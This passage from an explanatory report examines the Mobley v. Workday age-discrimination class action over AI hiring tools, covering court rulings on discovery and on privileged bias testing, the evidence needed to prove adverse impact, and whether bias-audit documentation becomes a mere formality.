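The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out how to identify members of the age group. Applicants would list the employers they had applied to since September 2020. An administrator would compare these with Workday's list of employers that had used its AI features, and the lawyers would ask those employers how the software had rated each applicant. The plaintiffs would eventually have to show that the software had not recommended them.

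More than 15,000 people joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' September request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that "there is no evidence" its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged in pre-trial discovery contained no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

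Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles a weak component test. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024. By those figures, about 92% of applications ended without an offer, so most applicants would report rejections whether or not the software was biased. A proper comparison needs rejection rates by age at both kinds of employer.

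The necessary records are in different hands:

| Question | Record needed | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the AI feature on? | Dated settings | Vendor and employer |
| How did it rate this applicant? | The score and the version of the tool | Employer owns it; vendor may store it |
| Did the recruiter follow the rating? | Log of the review | Employer |
| Which groups did applicants belong to? | Information that applicants gave voluntarily | Employer, if anyone |
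| What did the vendor know about bias? | Test results and complaints | Vendor |

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Workday did have to produce its own workforce diversity reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

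Beeler also let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret under attorney-client privilege. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday had not waived the privilege by telling the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tested for bias.

Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests for this reason. That may protect a company from bad results, but it also makes favorable ones harder to use, because an employer that relies on a test in court to show that its correction worked would probably have to disclose the data behind it. An employer should therefore decide before testing which results it will want to show outsiders.

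CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) recommends that, before signing a contract with a vendor, employers negotiate for access to their applicants' scores and the vendor's bias tests, and for the vendor's help in litigation. The invented employer built the assistant itself and keeps the logs, so it could show how the assistant rated each applicant without negotiating with a vendor, but it would also be the obvious party to sue.

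### When documentation becomes a formality

Much of this evidence supports critics of compulsory documentation. Local Law 144 had produced few visible audits, and the agency in charge overlooked most of the possible violations that state auditors found. The public knows that Workday tests for bias but not what the tests found. Companies also have a reason to avoid careful testing, because it can create evidence for their opponents. When the plaintiff asked for the group data that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias, the company answered that "no such data exists", according to the same court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A company can also complete every field of a compliance template without looking for bias or correcting it.

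Without records, neither outsiders nor courts can check anything. Mobley received a rejection email at 1:55 a.m., which suggests automation but does not reveal a score. Nearly four years after he sued, the two sides still disagree about which applicants the software assessed. Missing records can also hurt a company. CDF Labor Law warns that a plaintiff or enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the relevant data, which makes it riskier not to check for bias.

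The critics are right about documents that only certify that a test took place. Their case is much weaker against a file that contains the test cases, versions and raw outputs, because someone else can use it to find mistakes. The invented employer could give its file to an analyst who had no part in the investigation and ask them to reproduce the 8-point and 2-point gaps. If the analyst can't reproduce the gaps with full access to the system, an outside auditor or a court is unlikely to.
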